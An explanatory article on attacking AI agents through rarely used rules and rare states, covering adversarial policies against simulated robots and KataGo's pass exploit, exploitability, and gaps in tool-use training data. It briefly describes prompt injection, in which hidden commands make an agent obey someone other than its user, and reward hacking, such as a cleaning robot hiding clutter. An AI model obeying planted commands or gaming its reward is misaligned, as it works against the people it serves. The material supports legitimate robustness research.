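# Attacks on AI Agents Through Rarely Used Rules and Rarely Seen Situations

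## What it means to attack an agent through a rarely used rule

An AI agent is a program that takes actions and then has to deal with their results, such as one that plays a game, drives a car or operates other software. An agent can have an excellent success rate, which is how people usually judge agents, and still perform badly in situations that rarely came up in its training. An opponent who knows how to create those situations can make it fail repeatedly without breaking any rule.

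In an invented board game, each player has eight counters and wins by moving one of them to the far side. If nobody has crossed by move 80, the player with fewer counters left wins. An agent learns the game by playing a million games against itself. Nearly all of them end around move 30, and only a hundred run to move 80. In the shorter games it helps to have more counters, so the agent learns to capture whenever it can, and soon it beats everyone who plays it. Then an opponent who knows the move-80 rule gives away two counters, blocks the crossings with the other six, and shuffles them back and forth. The agent captures both counters, rates its own position as winning, and loses on move 80.

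### Agents, policies and search

The agent's *environment* is everything it acts on, along with the rules that decide what each action does. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field defines a *state* as a complete description of the situation at one moment. The agent may observe only part of the state, as a poker player sees only some of the cards. The agent's *policy* maps what it observes to what it does. An *episode* is one run from a start state to an end, here a single game. *Reward* is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to increase its expected total reward.

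Many game programs learn by *self-play*, playing against copies of themselves. The strongest also use *tree search*. Before each move, the program looks ahead from the current position, following promising moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. A neural network estimates who is winning there, and the program uses that estimate to update its evaluation of the moves that led there, then repeats the process from the current position. Each repetition is called a *visit*, and more visits per move usually mean stronger play. But the search still depends on the network's estimates, and in the toy game a search that looks ten moves ahead from move 30 never reaches the clause.

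### Three kinds of rarity

The toy agent failed on a rule that seldom applies. An agent can also fail when all the rules involved are used daily, because the state rarely arises or because the rules apply in an unfamiliar combination.

How often a rule applies depends on who is playing. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) measured this in a small game called army5x5a. When the game reaches its move limit, the side with more material wins. This rule decided 76 of 3,000 games (about 2.5%) between players who moved at random, but about half of the games between competent players. The study had language models write a game's rules as code from about 40 sample games. If a rule decides a fraction *r* of games, a sample of *N* games misses it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*, which is roughly 36% for *r* = 0.025 and *N* = 40. A program written from such a sample can therefore pass the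 study's accuracy check and still lack a rule that decides about half of the games between competent players.

A rare rule is useful for an attack only if an opponent can bring it into play and it changes the result. The same study tried a Connect Four rule that gives the win to whoever placed the last disc when the board fills up. The rule decided none of the random games, and a search program did equally well whether or not it accounted for the rule.

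Chess has clear examples of rare states. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of DeepMind's self-taught game program AlphaZero, uses test positions named after the physicist Roger Penrose. In one of them, Black has a queen, two rooks and three dark-squared bishops against White's king and four pawns. This almost never happens in ordinary games, though every piece moves as usual. The position is a draw because neither side can make progress, but a program that judged it by material would put Black far ahead.

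The effect also appears in less exotic positions. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Connect Four, which has an exact solver. The agent's moves matched the solver's best 78.5% of the time in games against itself, but only 58.9% of the time from positions reached through random legal moves. The comparison used only 56 random positions, and the solver scores quick wins above slow ones, so some of the mismatches may have delayed a win without giving it up.

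Situations that combine rules can be new to an agent to different degrees. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) tests models on puzzles that follow lists of rules. The puzzles become less familiar in four steps: a new puzzle under a known list, a new list of familiar rules, a pair of rules that never occurred together in training, and a rule that never occurred in training at all. An agent may handle two rules well separately without having learned anything about how they interact.

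*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) gives a sense of the size of the problem for language models that operate web pages. It tested models on tasks built from familiar page components. When the number of components per task rose from three to eight, the success rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 85% to 19%, and that of GPT-4o-mini fell from 97% to 46%. Longer tasks have more places to go wrong, which explains part of the fall. But if each component failed independently at the rate implied by the three-component tasks, the two models would still have succeeded on about 65% and 92% of the eight-component tasks. Something besides length made the combined tasks harder, probably the crowding of components on one page. The tasks were solvable, since the same models reached 61% and 88% with the method the paper proposes.

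### What the adversary may do

The agent under attack is the *victim*, and the player, user or program that tries to make it fail is the *adversary*. A *threat model* states what the adversary can do and know. The relevant one here comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019). The adversary acts in the same environment as the victim and takes only legal actions, while the victim's policy stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues justify the fixed policy on the grounds that operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

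A victim that has stopped learning is much easier to attack. When two agents learn by playing each other, each has to keep adapting to the other's changes. Once one of them stops learning, its replies follow fixed probabilities, like dice rolls, and the adversary can treat them as part of the environment. The adversary then faces an ordinary single-player learning problem, which standard reinforcement learning can work on. The result is an *adversarial policy*, a way of acting that makes this particular victim fail but is not good play in general.

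Gleave and colleagues let the adversary see only the victim's actions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the Go program KataGo with *gray-box access*, meaning that the attacker can run the victim's network on any input but cannot read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. Wang and colleagues also set a test for what counts as an attack, since a player that was simply stronger would beat the victim too. As evidence of a specific weakness in the victim, they look for a circle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats an ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary.

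The adversary does not have to be the victim's opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies open systems in which an attacker can introduce bystanders that take no direct part in the victim's task.

### Attacks and failures that look similar

Earlier attacks on trained agents mostly altered what the agent sees. Sandy Huang and colleagues did this to agents that played four Atari video games in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* reports that in Pong, one altered pixel in the video frames was enough to make the agent lose reliably. Such attacks require direct access to the victim's sensor data, which Gleave (2020) notes in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that attackers seldom have. The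 paper's example is that other drivers can influence what a car's camera records, but they cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. In an attack through a rare rule or state, the victim's observations are accurate. Attackers can also plant backdoors during training, which *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) includes in its survey of the field.

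The best-known attack on language-model agents is probably the planted instruction, in which someone hides a command in a web page or an email and the agent obeys it instead of its user. That attack works because the agent follows the wrong person's orders. An attack through a rarely used rule needs no hidden command. For example, a software tool may return an accurate error message that the agent mishandles because it has hardly ever seen one of that kind.

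Agents can also exploit a rule themselves, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for how little clutter is visible, so it might hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the gaming that models learn in training from the gaming they show later, in use. In both cases, the agent benefits from a gap in rules that people wrote, and those people are worse off. In the attacks described here, someone else benefits from a gap in the agent's own policy.

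### Simulated robots, 2019

Gleave and colleagues tested their threat model on simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker succeeded in 47% of episodes. An adversarial blocker, trained for 20 million steps and rewarded only for winning, succeeded in 86%. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

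To find out why the adversary won, the researchers hid it from the runner by replacing its real position in the runner's input with a constant, typical one. The blinded runner did much worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw of it. The adversary had to search for the particular postures that disrupted this runner, because strange behavior alone was not enough. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of episodes.

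The runner faced a state it had not met in training, but the rules of the race were the same as ever and no rarely used rule was involved. The method's success also varied. In a sumo game, where a player who falls loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than ordinary opponents did.

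### Average and worst case

An average score weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose the toy agent wins every game against ordinary opponents except the one in 10,000 that the 80-move clause decides. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its average is 0.9998, and knowing the clause would add only 0.0002. But it loses every game, and scores −1, against an opponent who can always force the clause. Ordinary tests will barely show this weakness, particularly since researchers typically train and test reinforcement-learning agents in the same environment, as Gleave told MIT Technology Review.

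*Exploitability* measures the worst case. It is the amount that a best possible opponent gains against a fixed agent beyond what perfect play by that agent would allow. In the form that *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives, put into words:

exploitability of a policy = (expected score of the best possible opponent against it) − (that opponent's expected score when both sides play perfectly)

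A perfect policy has exploitability zero. If perfect play in the toy game leads to a draw, worth 0, the toy agent's exploitability is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest the game allows. Strong programs can have exploitability above zero even in simple games. Kong and colleagues' agent played 60 games of Connect Four against itself and departed from the solver's best moves at least once in every game.

Match results can hide how exploitable an agent is. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, and played it against a program close to perfect play. The agent lost 0.72 units per game, which looks like a mediocre player's record. But the best possible opponent would have won about 2.39 units per game from it, slightly more than the 2.37 it could win from someone choosing moves at random. *PokaiTrainer* (2026)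 reports a similar result in competitive Pokémon battles, where an agent built on a common search method was competitive against fixed opponents but did worse against one optimised against it.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in games as large as two-player no-limit poker, which has around 10^160 decision points, or Go, which has more. Researchers can instead train an adversary and measure how much it wins, which proves that the victim is at least that exploitable. A failed attempt proves very little, since a better adversary may exist.

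The measure has another weakness, which Timbers and colleagues illustrate with two chess players. One is strong but loses to a single very clever line of play, and the other always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but the first is clearly better. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win. The robots of 2019 do poorly by this second measure, because their adversaries trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the robots had.

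## Why training visits these situations too seldom

An agent learns to handle a situation mostly by encountering it in training. Rare situations come up only a few times, and each encounter has little effect on a policy that millions of ordinary episodes are also shaping. The agent's own behavior can then make these situations even rarer.

### The arithmetic of rare encounters

Suppose a situation arises with probability *p* in each training episode, independently of the other episodes. One episode misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* episodes all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, which gives

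(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*)

The product *pN* is the expected number of encounters. With *p* = 1 in 100,000 and *N* = 100,000 episodes, the agent can expect one encounter, and the chance that it has none is 37%. It would need about 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one, because the chance of none is then e^(−3), or about 5%. With 10 million episodes, the expected number is 100 and the chance of none is practically zero.

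A hundred encounters may still teach the agent very little. If an episode lasts 200 time steps and the situation occupies five of them, those encounters account for 500 steps out of 2 billion, or one in 4 million. Training usually updates the network on batches of episodes. In batches of 1,000, about one batch in a hundred contains the situation, and only in one of its episodes.

The agent also has to try the right reply when the situation comes up. If it habitually favors another reply and tries the right one only once in 100 encounters, then 10 million episodes yield one useful encounter on average, and the chance of getting none is again 37%.

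A network can sometimes handle situations missing from its training data by generalizing from others. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to use software tools on examples with typos, duplicate tool names and misleading descriptions, but none in which a tool failed. They then tested it on tasks where the first tool call returned an error. The model recovered about 27% of the accuracy that a version trained on clean examples lost to such errors.

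### What the training loss leaves out

Suppose a policy π spends a share d(s, π) of its time steps in state s, and makes an error ℓ(s, π) there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training loss is then an average over states, weighted by visits:

L(π) = sum over all states s of d(s, π) × ℓ(s, π)

Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward instead of minimizing an error, but states that the policy visits more often weigh more there too. An adversary's opportunity depends on a different quantity:

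W(π) = the largest ℓ(s, π) among the states s that the adversary can force

A low L barely limits W. If the average loss is L, the error in a state with visit share d can be as high as L/d. With L = 0.001, the agent could be completely wrong in any one state that it visits less than a thousandth of the time. If a state takes up one step in 4 million, correcting the agent's error there lowers the loss by at most 0.00000025. An update that did so but slightly worsened play in common states would raise the loss, so training would tend to undo it.

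### How an agent shapes its own training data

The visit share d(s, π) includes π because a game-playing agent's training data change with its policy, whereas an image classifier trains on the same photographs whatever it predicts. The toy agent from the invented board game learned to win by about move 30, and as it got better at this, fewer of its games could reach the clause at move 80. Skill can also make a rule come up more often. In army5x5a, the small game where the side with more material wins at the move limit, competent players reached that rule much more often than random players did.

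*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear case of an agent losing access to data it needed. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 through self-play and beat the world champions in April 2019. In the game, two teams of five heroes fight over a map that also holds Roshan, a powerful neutral creature that stays in one place. Early in training, the agents were too weak to beat Roshan and learned never to go near it. They would have kept avoiding it after growing strong enough to win, because an agent that stays away collects no evidence that the fight has become worthwhile.

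Avoiding a state does no harm if nobody else can bring it about and the state offers nothing useful. But in self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent with the same habits. If those habits never lead to a certain kind of position, neither side forces the other into it, and the agent may first meet it against a different opponent.

### Why self-play does not guarantee perfect play

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A pair of strategies forms an *equilibrium* when neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Write u(A, B) for the first player's expected score when strategies A and B meet, and let A\* and B\* be an equilibrium pair with score v. The second player wants u to be low, and B\* is already a best reply to A\*. Therefore

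u(A\*, B) ≥ u(A\*, B\*) = v, for every strategy B

Even an adversary that knows A\* completely and has years to prepare cannot push A\*'s expected score below v. Since v is also the score when both sides play perfectly, A\* has an exploitability of zero. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy picks each option with probability 1/3, and no opponent can change its expected score of 0. The guarantee requires two players with opposed interests, because in a game with three players, two could combine against the third.

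Even an equilibrium strategy can contain bad replies in positions that its own earlier moves prevent. In any position the opponent can force, including those no ordinary opponent would choose, the strategy must play well enough that the opponent gains nothing by forcing it.

Wang and colleagues note in their study of KataGo that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. In the classic version, *fictitious play*, each player repeatedly computes an exact best reply to the average of the opponent's past play, and the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. An exact best reply must account for every position a player can reach against that average, however rare it is in actual games. Practical self-play instead makes small improvements based on the games it samples. It also usually keeps the latest network, although the convergence result applies to the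 average over all past play.

The agent's results against itself do not reveal the difference. In rock-paper-scissors, two copies of a program that always plays rock draw every game, so their average score is the same as under perfect play, and a network trained on those games would predict every result correctly. Yet an opponent who always plays paper beats the program every time. The guarantee requires the inequality above to hold for every B, but self-play tests it only with the agent itself as B, and perhaps with a few similar opponents.

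Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that this should matter less among strong players, because games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C. But Wang and colleagues built adversaries that beat KataGo, a Go program that beats human professionals, even though the same adversaries lost to most amateurs. Self-play does remove weaknesses that are easy to find, since one copy of the agent tends to discover them and the other learns to defend against them. The weaknesses that survive are likely to be ones that self-play explores badly, and finding them takes a different kind of opponent.

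### Shortcuts and forgetting

The toy agent learned that having more counters is good. This is a *shortcut*, a simple rule that works in nearly all training states but doesn't match the actual rules of the game. The full rule would add an exception for games heading for move 80. Very few training games got that far, so training provided very little evidence to distinguish the two rules, and a network can easily learn the simpler one.

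Language-model agents may use shortcuts of this kind to choose tools. In clean training examples, a tool's name and description reliably indicate what it does. Zhou and colleagues gave the correct tool a misleading description and added an attractive suffix, such as "Fast", to the name of a similar but wrong tool. In tests of this kind, accuracy fell by roughly 40% across the models they tried, compared with less than 5% for typos and rewording. Choosing tools by surface wording would explain the difference, but the experiment did not examine how the models chose. All the models except OpenAI's o4-mini were small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

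An agent can also lose what it has learned about a rare state. The same network weights produce its behavior in every state, so updates driven by common states can change its response in rare ones. In the example with batches of 1,000 episodes, the agent goes through about 100 updates between encounters with the rare state.

Berner and colleagues guarded against a form of forgetting they call strategy collapse. An agent that only has to beat its most recent version needs only a narrow set of strategies, and it may forget how to play against others. OpenAI Five therefore played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Each time it beat an older version, the system lowered that version's chance of being chosen again, so the agent practiced more against the versions it still struggled to beat. This helps the agent retain earlier strategies, but every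 opponent was a version of the same agent, so training would still miss any situation that none of them had created.

### Forcing the exposure

For Roshan, the developers changed the environment by setting the creature's health at random between zero and its full value in training games, so that some fights were easy and the agents could discover that winning one was worthwhile. The general reason for such measures, according to Berner and colleagues, is that an agent is unlikely to find a reward by chance if the reward comes only after a long and specific series of actions and every departure from the series leaves the agent worse off.

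Heroes in training games also began with random changes to their gold, armor, speed and other attributes, and the system drew the teams at random from the available heroes. The program always bought a fixed set of items for each hero in matches against people, but training varied the purchases so that the agents would learn to face opponents who used other items.

One of these measures probably did not matter. The agents had learned to move around as a group of five, which brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. The team then assigned heroes to particular paths and penalized them for leaving. A later comparison without this measure showed that it had little benefit.

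Training with 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early progress by only about 20%, although Berner and colleagues caution that the slowdown could grow later in training. The final program still supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the developers removed several items that let a player control extra units. Opponents played under the same limits, so the program's record applies to this reduced game.

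OpenAI Five's developers opened it to the public for four days in April 2019 to find out whether unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, and 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human side abandoned the game, it still won about 99%. This is good evidence that it had no weaknesses people could find and repeatedly exploit within a few days, but much weaker evidence about what an adversary trained on millions of games would find.

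Sony AI had the same difficulty when training its racing program, Gran Turismo Sophy. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) describes an "exposure problem," in which some situations come up only if an opponent cooperates. To practice a slingshot pass, for example, a car has to be close behind another on a long straight, which may happen only a few times in a race or not at all. The team built training scenarios that placed the car in variations of such situations, and made some of the opposing cars drive along chosen lines.

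Some work makes rare events more frequent in training and then corrects for the distortion. Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, studied a system that moves a phone or car user's computing service between nearby servers as the user travels. A server occasionally fails, with a probability of 0.01 per time step in their example, and a standard learner can miss how much this matters. Their method, *importance sampling*, generates failures more often in a simulator and gives each one less weight. If a simulator raised the failure rate from 0.01 to 0.5, for instance, each failure would count with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each normal step with a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The averages then come out right for the true failure rate, but the learner has seen far more failures. Siew and colleagues proved that the basic version of their algorithm converges to the best policy, and in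 simulations it reduced costs when servers failed. (Researchers also use importance sampling to measure how often a finished agent fails.)

The correction suits failures that happen by chance. In *FIRE*, the user's actions don't affect whether a server fails, so it is reasonable to weight failures by their natural rate. If an adversary could cause failures at will, that weight would be wrong, and a policy that was best on average could still be a poor defense. Randomizing Roshan's health gave the agents more practice without any such correction. KataGo's developers later did the same by starting some training games from positions that had caused trouble. In all these cases, the developers had to know which situation was missing before they could add it.

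### What tool-use training data contain

Language-model agents learn much of their tool use from *trajectories*, records of a model working through a task, including its tool calls and the tools' responses. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to reproduce the recorded actions, so how often it sees a situation depends on what the dataset's builders kept.

Many training datasets leave out failures on purpose. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, built 1.5 million trajectories with real tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They tested the tools on 871 usable servers, dropped the servers with tools that returned errors or malfunctioned, and kept 495. They later discarded trajectories in which a tool's response contained a failure. Models trained on the remaining data did better on standard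 tests. For example, Qwen2.5-32B's score on one widely used benchmark rose from about 62% to 70%. But the filtering left the models few chances to practice dealing with a broken tool. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, criticize earlier systems for relying on such "happy-path" trajectories, in which nothing goes wrong.

Few public training datasets include tasks for which the agent lacks the right tool or some necessary information. *When2Call* (2025) found only one that did, and lists the popular Hermes and APIGen collections among those without such tasks. Xu and colleagues, however, report that Hermes includes some tasks that call for no tool, which conflicts with *When2Call*'s account. Their own dataset includes requests that the available tools cannot satisfy.

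Errors are common in less heavily filtered data. *TL-Training* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found tool-calling errors in 17% of 12,247 trajectories that GPT-4 had generated for training another model. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' successful runs on the same 8,100 command-line tasks. All four models finished without an error message on only 1,700 of the tasks. At least one model therefore ran into an error on about 79% of the tasks, so the average rate per model was between 20% and 79%. On a harder set of tasks, one of the models met errors in about three of every ten turns, even in successful runs.

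*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 test runs by coding agents, of which 610 succeeded. It reports that some agents made a serious error, corrected it and completed the task. A dataset that kept only error-free runs would exclude those recoveries along with the failures.

Most of the errors in these studies are common, such as a mistyped command or a missing file. An agent can train on thousands of these without encountering a tool that changes its required inputs halfway through a task. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, concludes that training data still underrepresent recoverable failures, such as failed installations, version conflicts and unsuccessful repairs. The leading AI companies do not publish their training data, which may be different.

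Keeping failures in the data seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Terminal-World* (2026), leaving out failed runs hurt performance more than shrinking the dataset did. The failed runs probably also covered harder tasks, so practice at recovering from errors may explain only part of the effect. Yang and colleagues compared short and long successful runs on the same tasks. The larger of their two models scored 12.7% on a command-line benchmark when trained on the long runs, which contained more errors, and 13.9% when trained on the short ones. Examples of the agent inspecting the relevant files before acting helped more. Models trained on runs with many such checks scored 14.6%, against 11.8% for models trained on runs with few.

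Training on errors should teach a model to recover without also teaching it the mistake. Ye and colleagues left faulty calls in the record that the model reads but excluded them from the loss, so it could still learn from the steps that followed. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) tested a similar approach on agents that analyze satellite and aerial images. Agents trained on runs with failures and recoveries made fewer errors than those trained on error-free expert runs, and excluding the invalid actions from the loss reduced errors further.

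More recent projects collect recoveries deliberately. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) keeps runs in which the model notices an error, corrects it and makes progress, and drops those in which it repeats failed actions. *ReTerm* (2026) has a stronger model continue from states in which an agent failed, which produced about 10,000 successful recoveries. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) points out that such collections can go out of date during training, because the agent stops making the errors in them and starts making others.

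## Go: scoring and repetition rules that made a superhuman program lose

With enough search, KataGo plays Go far better than any human, but two published attacks used rules it had trained under to make it lose. One depends on how computer rules score stones that human players would treat as dead, and the other depends on a ban on repeating positions. Both rules are short and public, but these details almost never change which move is best in ordinary games.

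### The rules that matter here

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid, starting with Black. Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and takes its stones off the board. A player may *pass* instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

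The experiments used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp's *The game of Go* (2014) sets out in ten short statements. The rules use *area scoring*, in which players get one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in their *territory*. An empty region is a player's territory if it touches only that player's stones. If it also touches even one opposing stone, none of its points count for either player. White also gets a fixed bonus for moving second, called *komi*, which was 6.5 points in the tests of the first attack.

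A stone is *dead* if its owner could not save it. Human players seldom capture every dead stone. After two passes, they normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them, and if they disagree, they resume play or ask a referee. Tromp allows removal by agreement as an optional shortcut. A program that plays millions of games against itself needs automatic scoring, so dead stones usually stay on the board until the opponent captures them, and until then they can prevent the empty points around them from counting as territory. Under area scoring, capturing them doesn't lower a player's score, because a stone placed in one's own territory is worth the same point as the empty space it fills.

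The ban on repetition is called *superko*. Without it, two players could sometimes capture and recapture the same stones forever. Tromp's version, positional superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones on the whole board. Another version, situational superko, forbids the repetition only if it is also the same player's turn as before. According to Tromp, the difference matters "only in exceedingly rare cases".

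In a *seki*, or mutual standoff, whichever player moves there first loses stones. Suppose a black group and a white group share the same two empty points and have no other liberties. If Black fills one point, White can fill the other and capture Black's group. White would lose its group the same way by moving first. Both players therefore leave the points alone and pass once nothing else on the board is worth playing.

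### A game won by passing

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won by exploiting the scoring rule. Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a typical game. The adversary takes a corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them and win by a wide margin, but it passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. KataGo gets no points for the empty space around the scattered stones, while the adversary's corner counts in full because it contains no enemy stones.

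The effect can be large, as in this invented example. Black, the adversary, holds a corner of 80 points, counting both stones and empty space, and has 20 dead stones elsewhere. White has 70 stones. The remaining 191 points form one connected empty region that touches stones of both colors.

| Scoring | Black | White | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead stones stay on the board | 80 + 20 = 100 | 70 + 6.5 = 76.5 | Black wins by 23.5 |
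| Players remove dead stones first | 80 | 70 + 191 + 20 + 6.5 = 287.5 | White wins by 207.5 |

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against KataGo playing without search, choosing moves straight from its neural network. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last stone, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5% and its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

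The adversary's best version won 1,047 of 1,048 games against a KataGo network that, without search, plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of work by a single graphics processor of a standard type. That is 0.13% of the computation used to train the KataGo network, which took at least 15,881 GPU-days.

Random play did not reliably beat the same network. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple program that played random moves around the edge of the board, and it won 45% of its games as White and almost none as Black. Its wins came mostly from the komi. The trained adversary won with either color, often by more than 50 points. Playing without search, an older KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to the edge program and to another program that played random moves anywhere on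 the board. Further self-play evidently reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

### Why a little search stops the attack

The decisive rule here is only two moves away, whereas in the toy game described earlier it lay too many moves ahead for search to reach. If KataGo's search tries a pass followed by an opponent's pass, the game ends inside the search, and the program computes the actual score instead of using the network's estimate. The score shows a loss, so KataGo looks for another move.

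With only a few visits, the search may never try the opponent's pass, because the network evaluates the game as won. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary's win rate fell to 15% against KataGo with 8 visits per move. When the adversary used a slower method that simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. The attack did not work at 32 visits or more.

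The researchers estimate that this network ranks among the world's top 500 players at 8 visits and becomes superhuman at around 128. By these estimates, the pass attack beat a strong player but never a superhuman one. An early abstract, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". The published paper reports no such result for the pass attack.

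Outside attempts to repeat the attack fit the later figures better. In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one participant said that KataGo's creator, David Wu, had reproduced the bad passes with the network alone, but not with even a tiny amount of search. Wu also reportedly suspected a bug in the part of KataGo that plays matches between programs. The published paper lists him among those who confirmed the vulnerability.

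### Was it only a technicality?

Several Go players in the LessWrong discussion thought KataGo had not really lost. In their view, it had surrounded most of the board, and a human opponent would have conceded the dead stones inside. They thought KataGo passed because it had nothing left to gain, and an automatic scoring system then gave the game to the wrong side. One participant suggested KataGo deserved credit for playing the way its human users would want.

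A more specific objection was that KataGo may have lost under different rules from the ones it trained on. Its self-play games used Tromp-Taylor rules, except that players did not have to capture dead stones inside *pass-alive territory*. The objection would hold if the games it lost were played without this exception.

But the exception is narrow, and Wang and colleagues' tests included it. In their published definitions, KataGo's developers call a group pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. Pass-alive territory is a region bordered only by such groups, with at most one point that does not touch any of them. The large, loosely enclosed areas in the attack games did not qualify. One of the researchers told the forum that KataGo had never supported an area-scoring rule set under which it would have won the sample games. A participant who had argued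 that the training rules were different withdrew the claim after looking up the definition of pass-alive. The published paper adds that the team had switched off KataGo's options for passing in a more human way.

Probably the best answer to the objection is that KataGo stops making the losing pass, under the same rules, when it searches the moves that follow. If it had been playing to win under human scoring, search should not have changed its move. The network had misjudged the result under the rules in force.

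Other objections are stronger. Some participants pointed out that the network is meant to suggest moves for the search to check, and that people seldom run KataGo with so few visits. Training the network to recognize these positions without search might take capacity away from normal play, or make it pass so rarely that it annoys human opponents. The pass attack therefore mattered little to KataGo's users, but it is good evidence that a network can play at professional level and still estimate that it is almost certain to win a position it is about to lose by 86 points.

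Another criticism was that the result should not have surprised anyone, because textbooks already explain that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The researchers replied that most of the machine-learning experts they had spoken to beforehand expected the attack to fail.

### A common rule in an uncommon position

KataGo trained under many rule sets, chosen at random for each game and included in its network's input. Wang and colleagues report that the rules used in their tests were at least as common in training as any other combination. KataGo's creator estimated that these rules made up "a few %" of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting variants whose differences are irrelevant here. The network had trained on about 57 million games, so even a 3% share would be 1.7 million games.

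The combination of this rule with a suitable position was probably rare. KataGo must have a huge but unsecured area with dead enemy stones scattered through it, and passing must look attractive. The researchers suggest that games against their adversary were very different from those in KataGo's self-play. Nobody seems to have counted how often such positions came up in training, but the way KataGo learns supports this explanation. Its network learns to imitate the moves its search chooses, and in training the search used at least 100 visits per move, well above the 32 at which the attack stops working. Each such position would therefore normally have taught the network not to pass. It never learned this, which suggests that it encountered few of them.

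The positions are not inherently difficult for a neural network. The adversary's network is much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 layers of the main building block compared with 40. But near the end of the games, its score predictions were typically off by about 2 points, while KataGo's were off by more than 220. The adversary did have the advantage of training on these positions.

KataGo trained under several rule sets, which may also have made the lesson harder to learn. Some of its training games used territory scoring, the method of the Japanese rules, which awards points for surrounded space and captured stones. In KataGo's version, two passes start a cleanup stage instead of ending the game, and the players can then capture dead stones without losing points. A pass that is fatal under area scoring therefore does no harm. The network can tell the two cases apart only if one of its rule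 inputs can reverse its evaluation of the whole board. The researchers did not test whether this contributed to the mistake.

### Forbidding the pass

To check that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only if it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. They also stopped it from playing inside that territory. Otherwise, when it could not pass, it might have filled in its own liberties until its groups died.

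The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. KataGo's ordinary play weakened only slightly. The altered version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move. One drawback was that it tended to keep playing after the game was clearly decided.

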